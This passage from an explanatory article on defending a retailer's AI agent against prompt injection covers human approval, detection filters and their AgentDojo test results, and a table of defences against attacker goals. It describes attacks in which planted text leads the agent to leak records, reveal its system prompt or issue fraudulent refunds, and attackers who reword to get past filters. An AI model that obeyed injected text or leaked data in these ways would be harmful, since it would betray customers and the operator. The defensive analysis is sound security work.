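Marlow could strip invisible characters from every draft, then show the buyer the final text, the recipient and any attachments. OpenAI advises showing reviewers what an action will do, the data or system it affects and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. Tying the approval to the exact request, as SecureClaw does, prevents anyone from changing the request after it is approved.

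Approval also cannot undo a read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A reviewer can stop a reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may disclose them another way. Approval therefore works best for rare actions with a clear effect, such as a $500 refund or a change of bank account. The approver also has to be someone other than the person who benefits, because a dishonest customer would confirm her own refund.

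### What detection filters are still good for

Attackers who can adapt their wording have defeated many detection filters in tests. A filter still takes few resources to run and can stop common attacks, so fewer reach the other measures.

*CT0* (2026) compared three filters on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two fixed attacks on each task. Without a filter, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One filter cut this to two, and the agent completed 22 tasks in ordinary use instead of 23. Another let four attacks through and reduced the completed tasks to 13. A filter based on fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent finished its legitimate task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the filter. A company should therefore measure lost work as well as blocked attacks. The attacks didn't adapt, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters would perform against a determined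 attacker.

Filters and logs can also give early warning. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their method, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it works. If Marlow's software rejects ten lookups of other people's orders in one chat, an employee should look at that account.

A filter shouldn't make the final decision about anything serious. Serpa and colleagues advise against letting a language model be the only judge of an important outcome, and OpenAI gives the same advice about advisory checks in general. Marlow could still use a model to flag suspicious refund claims for an employee.

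### How the measures apply to each goal

None of the four main measures keeps a system prompt secret, but checks in code make a leaked rule much less useful. "Strong" in the table means the measure can stop the usual attack even if the attacker controls the model's output.

| Measure | System prompt | Other customers' records | Copy of a document store | Particular internal documents | Refunds, account changes, messages | What it leaves open |
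|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verified user's permissions | No | Strong | Partial: only what the user may open | Strong against staff, weak against planted text | Partial: only the user's own account | Impostors, and misuse of the victim's own rights |
| Checks in code before a tool runs | Reduces the harm | Partial: can block sending them out | No | Partial: can block outside recipients | Strong | False claims that satisfy the rules |
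| Separating private data from untrusted text | No | Strong against planted text | No | Strong against planted text | Partial: false values can still get through | Dishonest users, and tasks that need both |
| Human approval | No | Partial | No | Partial | Partial: best for rare, clear actions | Hidden content, tired reviewers, and data already read |
| Detection filters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | New wording, and attacks that look like ordinary text |
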